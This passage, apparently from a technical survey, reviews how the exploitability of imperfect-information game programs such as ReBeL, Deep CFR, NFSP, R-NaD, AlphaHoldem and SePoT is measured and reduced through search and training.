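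3. It averages the hand values at the start of the subgame over all the iterations and adds them to the network's training data.
4. It picks an iteration at random, follows that iteration's strategy to the edge of the subgame, and starts again from the public belief state it reaches there.

The untrained network's first estimates are meaningless. But subgames in the last betting round run to the end of the hand, so their values come from the rules of poker. The network learns these values first, which makes its estimates useful for training in the round before. This repeats for each earlier round until the estimates are accurate from the start of the hand.

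In the fourth step, one player takes a random action a quarter of the time, so the training data include unusual situations. The iteration is chosen at random because CFR's ranges vary widely between iterations, and the network must estimate values well for all of them. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues proved that, for an idealized network that stores every value exactly, the error falls to at most C/√T in any public belief state that can come up in play, where T is the number of iterations per search and C is a constant that depends on the game.

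In poker, ReBeL also has a policy network, trained on the strategies that the searches produce. This network gives CFR a good starting strategy, so each search needs fewer iterations. Generating the data for full hold'em took 90 machines with eight graphics processors each.

The poker program departs from the theory in one respect. Its developers replaced standard CFR with a form that queries the network about the average strategy's ranges, which change less between iterations. To make this efficient, they used a shortcut they have not proved sound. In practice, ReBeL beat Baby Tartanian8 by 9 ± 4 mbb/g with the shortcut, while a version trained with standard CFR lost by 10 ± 3.

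### Safety from a random iteration

In a real match, the opponent's strategy is hidden, so ReBeL can't compute the opponent's range. Unsafe search instead uses the range that its own solution predicts. In the Rock-Paper-Scissors variant, suppose the program moves second and CFR has computed a strategy for player 1 of 40.01% Rock, 39.99% Paper and 20% Scissors, which is almost exactly right. Always playing Paper is then a best reply, with an average profit of 0.0001 per game. An opponent who knows how the program works would switch to Scissors and win 2 every time.

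DeepStack guards against this with a gadget game. ReBeL instead runs the same procedure in a match as in training, without the random exploration. It picks one of CFR's iterations at random and assumes both players have followed that iteration's strategies.

This works because the average of CFR's iterations approaches an equilibrium, and a player can reproduce that average by drawing one iteration at random and playing its strategy. On some iterations, player 1 chooses Rock too often and the program answers with Paper. On others, player 1 chooses Rock too rarely and the program's answer changes. A single search may even produce a strategy of always playing Rock, as long as this happens in 40% of searches. An opponent who knows the algorithm and the network but not which iteration the program drew can do no better than respond to the average.

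The first few iterations can produce very poor strategies, so ReBeL uses a form of CFR that gives later iterations more weight, and it also samples those iterations more often.

If the value network's error is at most δ and each search runs for T iterations, the theorem says that ReBeL plays an ε-equilibrium with

ε = C₁·δ + C₂·δ/√T,

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the game. The second δ appears to be a mistake. With a perfect network, this formula would give an exact equilibrium after a single iteration, and the proof derives a bound of the form k₂·δ + k₃/√T. That has the same form as DeepStack's bound.

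According to Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, the constraints in earlier safe search methods made programs play worse, so every competitive program had used unsafe search at least some of the time. Their proof does not depend on how the network was trained, so DeepStack could also use the random iteration.

### Exploitability in turn endgame hold'em and Liar's Dice

Turn endgame hold'em is no-limit hold'em in which both players automatically check or call in the first two rounds. With at most three raise sizes, it has about 2 × 10¹¹ information sets. ReBeL trained on the game with varying cards, stacks and bet sizes. Its developers then measured its exploitability with one fixed set of four public cards and stacks of $20,000.

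ReBeL was about as exploitable as a strategy from 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game. Its developers note that top poker programs typically use between 100 and 1,000 iterations, so 125 is at the low end.

In the same experiment, a value network trained on random public belief states learned nothing useful. The search method was the same, so search does little good here without suitable training. The result does not show that DeepStack's networks were useless, because DeepStack generated more realistic ranges and grouped the hands to make learning easier.

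The second test was Liar's Dice. Each player secretly rolls one or more dice, and the players take turns making higher and higher claims about how many dice show a certain face. When one player challenges a claim, the players reveal the dice to see who wins. ReBeL searched two actions ahead, with 1,024 iterations per search. For comparison, its developers ran 1,024 iterations each of CFR and fictitious play on the whole game. Fictitious play is an older algorithm in which each player repeatedly best-responds to the other's average strategy.

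| Method | One five-sided die | One six-sided die | Two three-sided dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play on the whole game | 0.024 | 0.039 | 0.057 |
| CFR on the whole game | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ReBeL with fictitious play | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| ReBeL with CFR | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.017 |

*Exploitability per game.*

With one five-sided die, ReBeL was about 15 times as exploitable as the strategy that CFR computed for the whole game. A precomputed strategy is better when the game is small enough to solve in full, but ReBeL can also play larger games.

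Some of ReBeL's measured exploitability comes from the measurement itself. Each playthrough uses different random iterations and so gives a different strategy. The developers averaged the strategies from 1,024 playthroughs and computed a best response to the average. In the Rock-Paper-Scissors variant, a program that picks Rock in 40% of its searches, Paper in 40% and Scissors in 20% has zero exploitability. But if ten playthroughs happen to give Rock five times, Paper three times and Scissors twice, a best response to their average wins 0.1 per game because of an imbalance that exists only in the sample. This effect makes the figures in the table upper bounds. More playthroughs reduce it.

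### When no fixed strategy describes the program

Averaging over playthroughs does not work for a program that carries information over from earlier games, like Schmid's player who rotates through Rock, Paper and Scissors. Researchers used to test searching programs by querying them in every situation, writing the answers into a table and computing the table's exploitability. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) showed that this test can be badly misleading.

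In their example, player 1 secretly chooses Heads or Tails. A public coin flip then sends player 2 to one of two rooms, where player 2 also chooses Heads or Tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. Player 2 plays an equilibrium strategy whenever the probabilities of Heads in the two rooms average one half. Choosing Heads in the first room and Tails in the second is therefore a perfect strategy, and so is the reverse.

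A program could play Heads in whichever room it visits first, play Tails in the other, and keep those choices. A tester who queries both rooms, in either order, gets a table with zero exploitability. But the program always plays Heads in its first game, so an opponent who knows this is certain to win that game. After that, the two rooms balance and the program breaks even.

Šustr and colleagues therefore judge a program over a whole series of games. They call it (k, ε)-sound if, over any series of at least k games, it does at least as well as some fixed ε-equilibrium strategy would. Checking this directly is rarely practical, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of games. They instead distinguish three ways in which a program's play can agree with an equilibrium:

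- Under local consistency, each decision on its own matches some equilibrium, possibly a different one each time. This guarantees very little. If player 2 always plays Heads in the first room and plays Heads half the time in the second, each choice belongs to an equilibrium. Together they give Heads 75% of the time, and player 1 can win 0.5 per game.
- Under global consistency, some single equilibrium matches everything the program has done, but which one may depend on how the games went. The program in the example meets this condition. It can lose early on, but its average loss shrinks towards that of the equilibrium as the series goes on.
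- Under strong global consistency, the program follows one equilibrium that is settled in advance. Only here does the exploitability of the table always give the right answer.

An earlier search method, Online Outcome Sampling, is only locally consistent. It runs a sampling version of CFR on the whole game but concentrates the samples on the current situation, so it may approach different equilibria in different situations. In the two-room game, each run gave a strategy with an exploitability of about 0.001. But the strategy the program would actually play, which combines one choice from each run, had an exploitability of 0.17 even after a million iterations. Šustr and colleagues chose starting values that made the runs likely to diverge, so the size of the gap is not typical, but the result shows that the problem can occur.

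They put DeepStack, Libratus and ReBeL in the strongest category. That category fits the methods as the theory describes them better than it fits the programs that played the matches. Libratus, for example, used unsafe solving once in each hand and added to its blueprint overnight.

### ReBeL in full hold'em

ReBeL's developers tested it against LBR in full no-limit hold'em. LBR had to call in the first two rounds and could fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in in the last two. It lost to ReBeL by 881 ± 94 mbb/g (± one standard deviation). Under the same rules, LBR had lost to DeepStack by 383 mbb/g.

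Neither loss is strong evidence of low exploitability, because LBR also lost with these options to Full Cards, which was highly exploitable through other bet sizes. ReBeL adds an opponent's unfamiliar bet to its subgame instead of translating it, so it should not have the same weakness. A test with a longer list of bets would have checked this, but ReBeL's developers report none.

ReBeL also played 7,500 hands against Dong Kim, who had done best of the four professionals in the Libratus match. Kim played from home, up to four games at a time, and was paid $0.75 to $2 a hand depending on his results. ReBeL took less than two seconds per hand on average in self-play and never more than five seconds for a decision. After adjustment for luck, Kim lost 165 ± 69 mbb/g (± one standard error), which is statistically significant. He had lost to Libratus by only 29 ± 78. The difference of 136 has a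 standard error of about 104, so it does not show that ReBeL is the stronger program.

Matches against other programs do not suggest that ReBeL is stronger than Libratus. ReBeL beat Baby Tartanian8 by 9 mbb/g, far less than Libratus's margin of 63. It beat Slumbot by 45 ± 5 mbb/g. ReBeL's developers instead emphasize how little poker knowledge it uses. It does not group hands, it uses one value network for all situations, and people supplied little beyond a short list of bet sizes.

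"Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games" reports no match in which ReBeL played without search. Such a match would not have isolated the effect of search, because ReBeL's networks learned from search results. Even its policy network playing alone would benefit from the searches done in training.

### Student of Games

Several of DeepStack's developers combined self-play with gadget games in a program that plays chess, Go, no-limit hold'em and the board game Scotland Yard. In *Student of Games*, Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021) describe its search, which starts with a small tree and alternates between improving the strategy with CFR and adding promising continuations. They point out that ReBeL's guarantee requires the same search algorithm in matches as in training, whereas their program can search for longer in a match than it did in training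 and keep its guarantee.

After a first search and D further ones, its exploitability is at most

(5D + 2) · (F·ε + N·U·√(A/T)),

where ε is the error in the value estimates, F the number of points where the tree stops, N the number of information sets inside it, U the largest possible difference in value, A the largest number of actions and T the number of iterations. As with DeepStack, the bound grows in proportion to the number of searches.

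The theorem also measures value errors more sensibly than DeepStack's theorem did. In the coin game, suppose Heads has a probability of 0.501. In equilibrium, player 2 always guesses Heads, so Heads is worth −1 to player 1 and Tails is worth 1. A network that values both at 0 would have a total error of 2 by DeepStack's standard. But both sides are worth 0 if player 2 guesses each half the time, and that strategy scores only 0.002 less on average than always guessing Heads. Schmid and colleagues therefore accept values that result from any nearly optimal strategy.

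"Student of Games" measured exploitability exactly in Leduc hold'em and on a small Scotland Yard map. Each test fixed a random seed and ran the search in every public situation, from the start of the game onwards, so that each search built on the earlier ones. It then computed the exploitability of the combined strategy. Repeating the test with 50 seeds showed how much the result varied. This is a harsher test than averaging over playthroughs, because the best response knows how the random choices turned out. It would be unsuitable for ReBeL, whose safety depends on keeping its random choices secret.

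Exploitability fell as the network trained for longer. It also fell when the program searched more with the same network.

Search does not always help. Schmid and colleagues also tested a common method that guesses the hidden cards at the start of each simulation and then looks ahead much as a Go program does. In Leduc, the best version they found had an exploitability of 465 thousandths of a chip per hand, compared with 78 for their best policy network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which used no search.

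In full hold'em, Student of Games beat Slumbot by 7 ± 3 mbb/g. LBR, when limited to folding or calling, lost to Student of Games by 434 ± 9 mbb/g, about as much as it had lost to DeepStack and Full Cards under the same limit.

### When there are too many possible positions

ReBeL and Student of Games both have to consider every private hand a player may hold. Two-player hold'em has at most about 1.6 million combinations of the two players' hands, and the programs can handle each player's range separately. Other games hide far more information. In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Zhang and Sandholm (2025) calculate in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* that a player may face more than a billion possible positions.

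A full subgame would be even larger, because it must include the positions that White considers possible, those that Black might then consider possible, those that Black might think White considers possible, and so on. This chain can lead to more than 10¹⁸ positions. In an example from Zhang and Sandholm, nine such steps connect two positions that are each reached after only two moves by each side.

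The program keeps only the positions it considers possible and those that its opponent might consider possible as a result. Kubíček and colleagues describe this as one of the two main approaches to subgame solving, alongside the one used in poker.

Leaving out positions removes the guarantee of safety. An earlier paper by Zhang and Sandholm, *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021), proves that the method can make a program more exploitable than its blueprint. In the medium-sized games they tested, though, it always reduced exploitability, even when the program searched at every decision. The paper also shows that the program can restore the guarantee by permanently adding each solution to its blueprint or by searching only at certain information sets.

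Their Fog of War program, Obscuro, uses neither. On each move, it samples a few hundred of the possible positions, builds a gadget game from them and from its previous search, and solves it with a form of CFR. Stockfish, an engine for ordinary chess, estimates the values at the edge of the tree as if both players could see the whole board. Running on a desktop computer, Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the best earlier program and won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked human player.

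Nobody has measured Obscuro's exploitability, and even the usual definition of safe search is hard to apply to it. Zhang and Sandholm note that neither its previous search nor its new one gives a strategy for the whole game, so it makes little sense to ask which is less exploitable. Obscuro also limits how much it randomizes, and often plays its most probable move without randomizing at all. With this limit, it scored 70.2% against a version that randomized more freely. But the limit could also make Obscuro more exploitable, because an opponent who could predict all of its moves would in effect be playing ordinary chess against a player who can't see the board.

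## Policy networks that play without search

A policy network needs only a single run through the network, called a forward pass, to choose an action. ReBeL's policy network learned from the results of searches, but other networks learn from self-play without search. Training fixes their strategy before play begins, so in a small game a tester can compute its exploitability exactly by querying the network at every information set.

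### Why self-play can go in circles

The simplest way to train a policy network is to let it play against itself and reinforce the actions that win. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the network can then cycle through the three choices, like players who each best-respond to the other's latest choice. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) proved in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* that strategies trained with a broad family of learning rules can cycle like this forever. In two-player zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every action, these strategies keep returning close to where they started.

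The latest strategy in CFR may not converge, so CFR uses the average of its strategies instead. Averaging is easy with a table, which can hold a running total for every action, but harder with networks, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their strategies. Neural fictitious self-play and Deep CFR therefore train an extra network to imitate the average. Regularized methods instead change the game's payoffs so that the latest strategy converges.

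*Approximate Exploitability*, by Timbers and colleagues, gives an example of how badly ordinary reinforcement learning can do. They trained a network on 100,000 games of Leduc hold'em using the standard algorithm A2C with its default settings. Averaged over the two seats, a best response to the network won 2.39 chips per hand, slightly more than the 2.37 that a best response to a random player would win. A near-equilibrium strategy won only 0.72 per hand from the network, so a match between the two would not have revealed most of the network's weakness.

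### Neural fictitious self-play

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) introduced neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which approximates fictitious play with two networks for each player. The best-response network uses reinforcement learning to estimate each action's value against the other player's average strategy, and picks the action with the highest value. The average network learns to imitate the player's best responses throughout training, and its strategy is the final result.

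If the players used only their average networks, they would produce no new best responses to imitate. Each player therefore uses its best-response network in about one hand in ten. The examples of best-response play go into a memory that keeps a random sample from all of training. When Heinrich and Silver kept only recent examples, the strategy diverged.

In Leduc, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06. For comparison, Heinrich and Silver trained players that always used their latest best response. Their strategy was highly exploitable, as expected of one that never randomizes, and its average over time did not approach an equilibrium either. Heinrich and Silver explain that such players encounter only a narrow set of situations, whereas NFSP's slowly changing average strategy gives the networks steadier data.

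In limit hold'em, NFSP was tested only in matches. It lost to the top three programs of the 2014 competition by 52, 17 and 14 mbb/g, with margins of error of about 9 mbb/g. NFSP always took the action to which its average network gave the highest probability. This had improved its results against one of the three programs, but a player that never randomizes is usually easier to exploit.

### Deep CFR

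Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, replaced CFR's regret table with neural networks. In each iteration, Deep CFR does the following for each player:

1. It plays through a sample of hands, trying every action for that player and drawing one action at a time for the opponent. Both players' strategies come from regret matching on their networks' current estimates.
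2. It stores the regrets it observes in a memory, which keeps a random sample from all iterations if it fills up.
3. It trains a new network from scratch to predict the average of the stored regrets.

At the end, it trains a policy network on the strategies from all the iterations, and this network plays the game.

The regret network can learn an average even though CFR uses a total. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) gives the expected output for action a at information set I after T iterations as

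Rᵀ(I, a) / Σₜ qₜ(I),

where Rᵀ(I, a) is the total regret and qₜ(I) is the probability that the sampling in iteration t reaches I. The denominator is the same for every action, so it cancels out in regret matching. Totals of 30, 10 and −20 give the same strategy as outputs of 3, 1 and −2: the first action three quarters of the time, the second a quarter of the time and the third never.

Brown and colleagues measured exploitability exactly in a limit version of flop hold'em with over a billion information sets. Deep CFR's exploitability was 37 mbb/g and NFSP's was 47 mbb/g. These figures sum the losses in both seats, so the averages per hand are 18.5 and 23.5. Deep CFR's network has only 98,948 parameters, but it was about as exploitable as a table-based strategy with 3.6 million groups of decisions.

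For full limit hold'em, they report matches against NFSP and against strategies that CFR had computed for abstractions of three sizes.

| Program | Against NFSP | 3.3 million groups | 33 million groups | 330 million groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep CFR | 43 | 6 | −6 | −11 |
| NFSP | – | −40 | −49 | −55 |

*Winnings in mbb/g, all ± 2.*

Deep CFR played almost evenly against a strategy computed with the largest abstraction, which is about the size of those Polaris used in 2007. But Polaris was quite exploitable, so doing well against such a strategy is little evidence that Deep CFR is hard to exploit.

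### Regularized Nash dynamics

Perolat and colleagues stop the cycling by changing the payoffs. If a player chooses action a and the opponent chooses b, the player receives

r(a, b) − η · log(π(a)/μ(a)) + η · log(π′(b)/μ′(b)),

where r is the ordinary payoff, π and π′ are the two players' current strategies, μ and μ′ are fixed reference strategies, and η sets the strength of the change. Players pay a penalty for actions they choose more often than their reference does, and the opponent receives the penalty, so the game remains zero-sum. In this altered game, the latest strategies converge to an equilibrium without averaging.

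A larger η speeds up convergence but moves the equilibrium further from that of the original game. To remove this error, the method uses the solution as the new reference and solves the game again. Suppose the reference in Rock-Paper-Scissors is the Rock-heavy strategy (half Rock, a quarter each of Paper and Scissors) and η is 0.1. The altered game's solution is about 34% Rock, 35% Paper and 31% Scissors, which cuts exploitability from 0.25 to 0.03. Repeating the step brings it below 0.01. Perolat and colleagues proved that the sequence of solutions converges to an equilibrium of the original game if every equilibrium uses all the actions, and they conjecture that it also converges in other cases.

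In the experiments with neural networks in Leduc, gradually reducing η from 1 to 0.05 gave the best result, an exploitability of 0.05 compared with 0.06 for the original NFSP. However, training could diverge when η became too small. In 2022, Perolat and others used a version called regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD) to train a network for Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see what the opponent's pieces are.

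### The 2025 comparison

These early results are now mostly of historical interest. They come from different implementations. Leduc also has only 936 information sets, so a network can visit all of them many times, whereas in a large game it must play well in situations it has never seen.

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared seven algorithms by exact exploitability in five games with 6 million to 27 million information sets. None is poker. One is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The others are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex (a game of connecting opposite sides of a board) in which players cannot see each other's moves.

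They wanted to know whether the specialized algorithms are needed at all. Policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely when it does better than expected, had a poor reputation in games with hidden information. But one of them, magnetic mirror descent (MMD), had done well. It chooses each new strategy to maximize

E[q(A)] − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, πₜ),

where q(A) is the value of the chosen action, KL measures how far apart two strategies are, ρ is a reference strategy, πₜ is the current strategy, and α and η are constants. The first term rewards winning, the second keeps the strategy near the reference, and the third limits the size of each step. Rudolph and colleagues noticed that PPO and PPG, two general-purpose policy-gradient methods, have components that do the same three jobs.

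Every algorithm trained a network with three layers of 512 units for 10 million steps. Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings of each algorithm in each game, with three runs per setting. They then ran the best five settings ten more times each, for a total of 7,000 runs.

| Algorithm | Approach | Exploitability compared with the others |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG, MMD | General policy gradient | Lowest overall, and about equal to each other |
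| R-NaD | Regularized policy gradient | Sometimes close to the lowest, usually higher |
| NFSP | Fictitious play | Sometimes close to the lowest, usually higher |
| PSRO | Best responses to mixtures of earlier strategies | High, except in some runs of one Hex game |
| ESCHER | CFR with networks | High in every game |

PSRO sometimes found an equilibrium in one Hex game, but the first player can always win that game without randomizing, so it is a poor test of whether an algorithm can learn to randomize.

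The settings greatly affected the results. Policy-gradient methods usually include an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability over several actions. On average, they did best here with a bonus weight between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in popular software range from 0 to 0.01. Using such low weights may be why earlier papers found these methods so weak, and may have contributed to the A2C network's poor result in Leduc.

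Rudolph and colleagues stress that they have not proved policy-gradient methods superior in general. Four of the five games are similar, only one algorithm represented each specialized approach, and longer training or other settings might change the ranking. Deep CFR was not tested, so the comparison does not contradict its lead over NFSP in flop hold'em.

### AlphaHoldem

AlphaHoldem (Zhao et al., 2022) applied PPO to full two-player no-limit hold'em. It won matches against strong programs, including Slumbot, while taking only a few milliseconds per decision. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) describes AlphaHoldem's network as processing the cards and the betting separately and combining the outputs only at the end.

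AlphaHoldem trains against a league of its own earlier versions so that its opponents vary. The league has a fixed size, and a new version replaces the lowest-rated member if it has a higher rating. Training against older versions makes the network less likely to lose its ability to beat them. But the ratings come from match results, so the league selects versions that win, which are not necessarily the least exploitable.

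Nobody has computed the exact exploitability of AlphaHoldem or any other program for the full no-limit game. Murgoci and colleagues list AlphaHoldem among programs with low exploitability but cite no lower bound from LBR or any other test. LBR has lost to other policy networks in no-limit hold'em, but those results don't show how it would do against AlphaHoldem.

### AlphaExploitem

Murgoci and colleagues extended AlphaHoldem's design in May 2026 so that the network could learn to exploit weak opponents. Their program, AlphaExploitem, also reads a record of earlier hands against the same opponent. It trains against the league, against a larger collection of its own past versions, and against deliberately flawed players, such as one that almost always raises and one that almost always folds.

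The tests were in Kuhn and Leduc poker, where it was possible to compute how much a best response would win from each flawed player. The Leduc tests used eight players from the training set and twelve new ones.

| Strategy | Players from training | New players |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to each player | 1.53 | 1.92 |
| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| AlphaExploitem without the earlier hands | 0.54 | 0.52 |
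| Equilibrium strategy | 0.41 | 0.53 |

*Average winnings in Leduc, in big blinds per hand.*

AlphaExploitem won about 72% of the most it could have won from familiar players and 60% from new ones. Hiding earlier hands from the same network halved its winnings, so about half came from adapting to the opponent.

The best-response figures are the exact exploitabilities of the flawed players. Murgoci and colleagues report no exploitability figure for AlphaExploitem itself. They played it against an equilibrium strategy, and it nearly broke even, but an exploitable player can do the same, as the Rock-heavy player shows.

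AlphaExploitem plays a fixed strategy when the earlier hands are hidden, so its exploitability in Leduc would be easy to compute. If it can see those hands, the test would have to cover a whole session, because an opponent could pretend to be weak and then punish the network for adapting. Nearly all the flawed players kept to one strategy. The exception, in Kuhn poker, switched every 50 hands between a very aggressive style and constant folding.

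### Separating training, approximation and search

A policy network may be exploitable because its training method leads to the wrong strategy, because the network reproduces the right strategy inaccurately, or because it has no search to correct its errors during play.

The comparison by Rudolph and colleagues is the best evidence on training methods, because every algorithm had the same network size, games and number of steps. Brown and colleagues' test in flop hold'em also used the same network design for NFSP and Deep CFR, and NFSP's exploitability was about a quarter higher.

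Brown and colleagues varied parts of Deep CFR separately to isolate approximation error. Sampling fewer hands per iteration made exploitability fall more slowly, but it reached the same final level. When the regret network was trained for fewer steps, exploitability fell just as fast at first but leveled off higher. Larger networks lowered the final level up to a point. With a complete table, CFR's exploitability would keep approaching zero, so most of the exploitability that remains in Deep CFR probably comes from approximation error.

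Their theorem predicts such a floor. As the number of iterations grows, each player's average regret is at most

4 · |I| · √(|A| · Δ · ε),

where |I| is the number of information sets, |A| the largest number of actions, Δ the range of possible winnings, and ε the amount by which the network's prediction error exceeds the lowest achievable. The bound is far too loose to give a useful figure for poker, but it shows that more iterations cannot make up for an inaccurate network.

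Approximation error also depends on how the network is trained. When Brown and colleagues kept adjusting one regret network instead of training a new one of the same size in each iteration, the final exploitability was about 50% higher. They suspect that the reused network got stuck in a poor solution as its training target changed.

In Deep CFR, the policy network that imitates the average strategy adds error. Steinberger (2019) removed this network in *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*. His method stores the regret networks from all iterations, draws one at random for each game and follows its strategy throughout, which reproduces the average strategy. The method was less exploitable than Deep CFR and beat it in matches.

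Heinrich and Silver added errors to an exact, table-based form of fictitious play. Random errors in the best responses made the strategy more exploitable, but it kept improving at every level of error they tried. When they replaced the exact average with one that gave the latest strategy a constant weight, progress seemed to level off. Inaccurate averaging may therefore do more lasting harm than noisy best responses.

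None of these experiments tests the effect of search, but table-based methods show how little exploitability a strategy can have without it. Rudolph and colleagues also used such methods to solve their four tic-tac-toe and Hex games, and the best of these methods brought exploitability below 0.001 in all four. Their MMD program had an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in one of the tic-tac-toe games and 0.20 in one of the Hex games. Neither the tables nor the networks used search, so the gap comes from approximation and from learning on a limited sample of games. Search during play might still correct some of these errors. To find out how many, researchers would have to compare the exploitability of the same trained network with and without search.

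## Search added to a trained policy network

*Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Burch and Lisý, 2023) makes this comparison for networks trained with regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD). These networks can make obvious mistakes. In one simplified Battleships position, the opponent's last ship could be in only two places, which left five squares worth shooting at. After three days of training, the network chose one of the five less than 45% of the time. The paper's method, SePoT, leaves the network unchanged and uses search during play to correct such errors.

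### SePoT

SePoT gets the values at the edge of its search from a second network, the critic, which learns from the same self-play games as the policy network. For any position, the critic estimates the result against each of several continuations, which are modified versions of the policy network's strategy. As in Modicum, the opponent chooses among the continuations, but Modicum's developers had to prepare them separately, while SePoT learns them during training. After each training step, SePoT measures how the network's strategy changed in the sampled games and adjusts whichever of its ten modifications is closest to that change. Each step should improve the strategy against the current opponent, so these changes point towards strategies that a real opponent might adopt.

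The critic evaluates complete positions, with both players' cards visible, so it doesn't need the players' ranges. The ranges matter only when the opponent chooses a continuation. Suppose the program holds either a strong hand or a weak one, and the opponent can call or fold. If the opponent calls, the strong hand is worth 4 to the program and the weak one −3. If the opponent folds, either hand is worth 1. When the two hands are equally likely, the opponent does better to call, and the position is worth 0.5. When the program has the strong hand 90% of the time, calling would give the program 3.3, so the opponent folds and the position is worth 1. DeepStack and ReBeL learned this dependence on ranges by training their value networks on solved subgames. SePoT calculates it when needed, so its training requires no search.

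During play, SePoT can start a search at any decision:

1. It lists every position that fits the public information.
2. It queries the policy network about all the program's earlier decisions, for every hand the program might hold, and calculates the program's range from the answers.
3. It uses the critic to estimate what each of the opponent's hands is worth if both players follow the policy network. These values become the payoffs for stopping in a gadget game.
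4. It solves the gadget game with 800 iterations of CFR+.

DeepStack has to search at every decision because each search supplies the stopping payoffs for the next. When the critic supplied these payoffs instead, the strategy was only slightly more exploitable in Leduc hold'em and a small version of Goofspiel. In Goofspiel, each player holds a set of numbered cards and bids one for each prize card. The higher bid wins the prize, and the players never see each other's bids.

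For the main test, Kubíček and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting points in each of these two games. They computed exploitability with and without search every 500 training iterations, up to iteration 75,000. Exploitability was the same or lower with search in both games. In Goofspiel, searching two or three actions ahead for each player gave similar results, and both depths gave lower exploitability than searching one action ahead or using the network alone. Search still helped late in training, so its benefit was not limited to undertrained networks.

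When Kubíček and colleagues replaced the learned continuations in Goofspiel with 22 that they had designed by hand, the one-action search became less exploitable. The learned continuations evidently did not cover some of the ways an opponent could adapt.

In larger games, SePoT could be evaluated only through matches, which it played against separately trained R-NaD networks. It searched only when the subgame had fewer than a set number of possible histories, at most 100,000, and otherwise followed its policy network. With a win worth 1 and a loss −1, it averaged 0.84 per game in Battleships on a 5 × 5 board and 0.42 on a 7 × 7 board. In Goofspiel with 8 or 13 cards, it averaged less than 0.04. Most Goofspiel subgames were over the limit, so SePoT rarely searched, and the small gain is weak evidence of how useful search would be there if it were feasible.

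### Making large subgames searchable

*Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) uses a learned abstraction to make search feasible without the game's real rules. Its program, LAMIR, sorts the information sets in each public situation into a limited number of groups, learns to predict how the game moves between groups, and then searches this simplified game.

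In five-card Goofspiel and Oshi-Zumo, another bidding game, LAMIR was less exploitable than an R-NaD network with the same amount of training, provided it had enough groups of information sets. In Goofspiel, 30 groups were enough to give every information set its own group, but LAMIR was still somewhat exploitable, mainly because it predicted the rewards imperfectly. A learned model therefore adds a source of error that a search using the exact rules doesn't have.

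In larger versions of Goofspiel, LAMIR could search at every decision, and it won from 54% of its games against R-NaD networks up to 80% in the largest version, with 15 cards. However, LAMIR doesn't model chance events, so it isn't suited to poker in its current form.

### Training the network during play

SePoT and LAMIR both solve the subgame with CFR+, which needs an explicit game tree. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* describes a search that does not need one, because it trains the policy network further on the current situation. A second network, the belief model, generates sequences of earlier actions that could have led to this point. The program plays each one out to the end of the game, updates a copy of the policy network, and repeats until time runs out. It discards the changes after each game, because changes made for one subgame had worsened the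 network's play in others.

The method can imitate a gadget game, in which the opponent chooses between stopping and entering the subgame. A small temporary network makes this choice, and each update to the policy network is weighted by the probability of entering. The critic supplies the payoff for stopping.

Without the gadget, the search is unsafe, but R-NaD's penalty for departing from a reference strategy offers some protection. The reference normally changes during training, but Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm keep it fixed at the original network's strategy during play.

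For example, suppose a Rock-Paper-Scissors program expects its opponent to choose Paper 34% of the time and Rock and Scissors 33% each. The expected payoff of Scissors is then 0.01 higher than that of Paper and 0.02 higher than that of Rock. An unrestricted search would always choose Scissors, which has an exploitability of 1. If the reference is an even mixture and the penalty has a strength of 0.2, the search chooses Rock 32% of the time, Paper 33% and Scissors 35%, which has an exploitability of about 0.017.

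Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm proved a general bound for a fixed reference. If the program solves the whole game with the penalty, then

new exploitability ≤ ε + R · √(4ε/η),

where ε is the exploitability of the reference strategies, summed over both players, R is the largest payoff and η is the strength of the penalty. For payoffs of at most 1, a penalty of 0.2 and an ε of 0.02, the bound is 0.65, which allows exploitability to increase more than thirtyfold. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 lowers the bound only by a factor of about ten. The bound also doesn't cover a program that solves one subgame and uses its old strategy elsewhere, as programs do in practice.

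### When the network is already close to equilibrium

Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm tested the method in the hardest case for search, starting from networks with an exploitability below 0.02 in Rock-Paper-Scissors and a matching game. These networks have little room to improve, and any noise in the search is likely to make their play worse.

Unsafe search with a moving reference drifted towards a best response to the assumed opponent and became increasingly exploitable. A fixed reference kept the strategy near equilibrium, though it drifted further when the penalty was weaker. With the gadget, exploitability first rose because the temporary network started with random choices, then fell and settled slightly above its starting level. The guarantee for gadget games assumes exact payoffs for stopping, and the critic's estimates were slightly inaccurate.

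The same pattern appeared in complete games. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm took three networks from different stages of training in five-card Goofspiel, Leduc and a tiny version of Battleship, searched at every decision for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, and computed the exact exploitability of the combined strategy. Every search method improved the highly exploitable networks. But with the best networks in Goofspiel and Leduc, search with the gadget slightly increased exploitability, even with more time. The researchers suspect that early searches stopped before they had converged and that their errors carried over into later ones. The critic, the belief model and the randomly sampled games added further noise.

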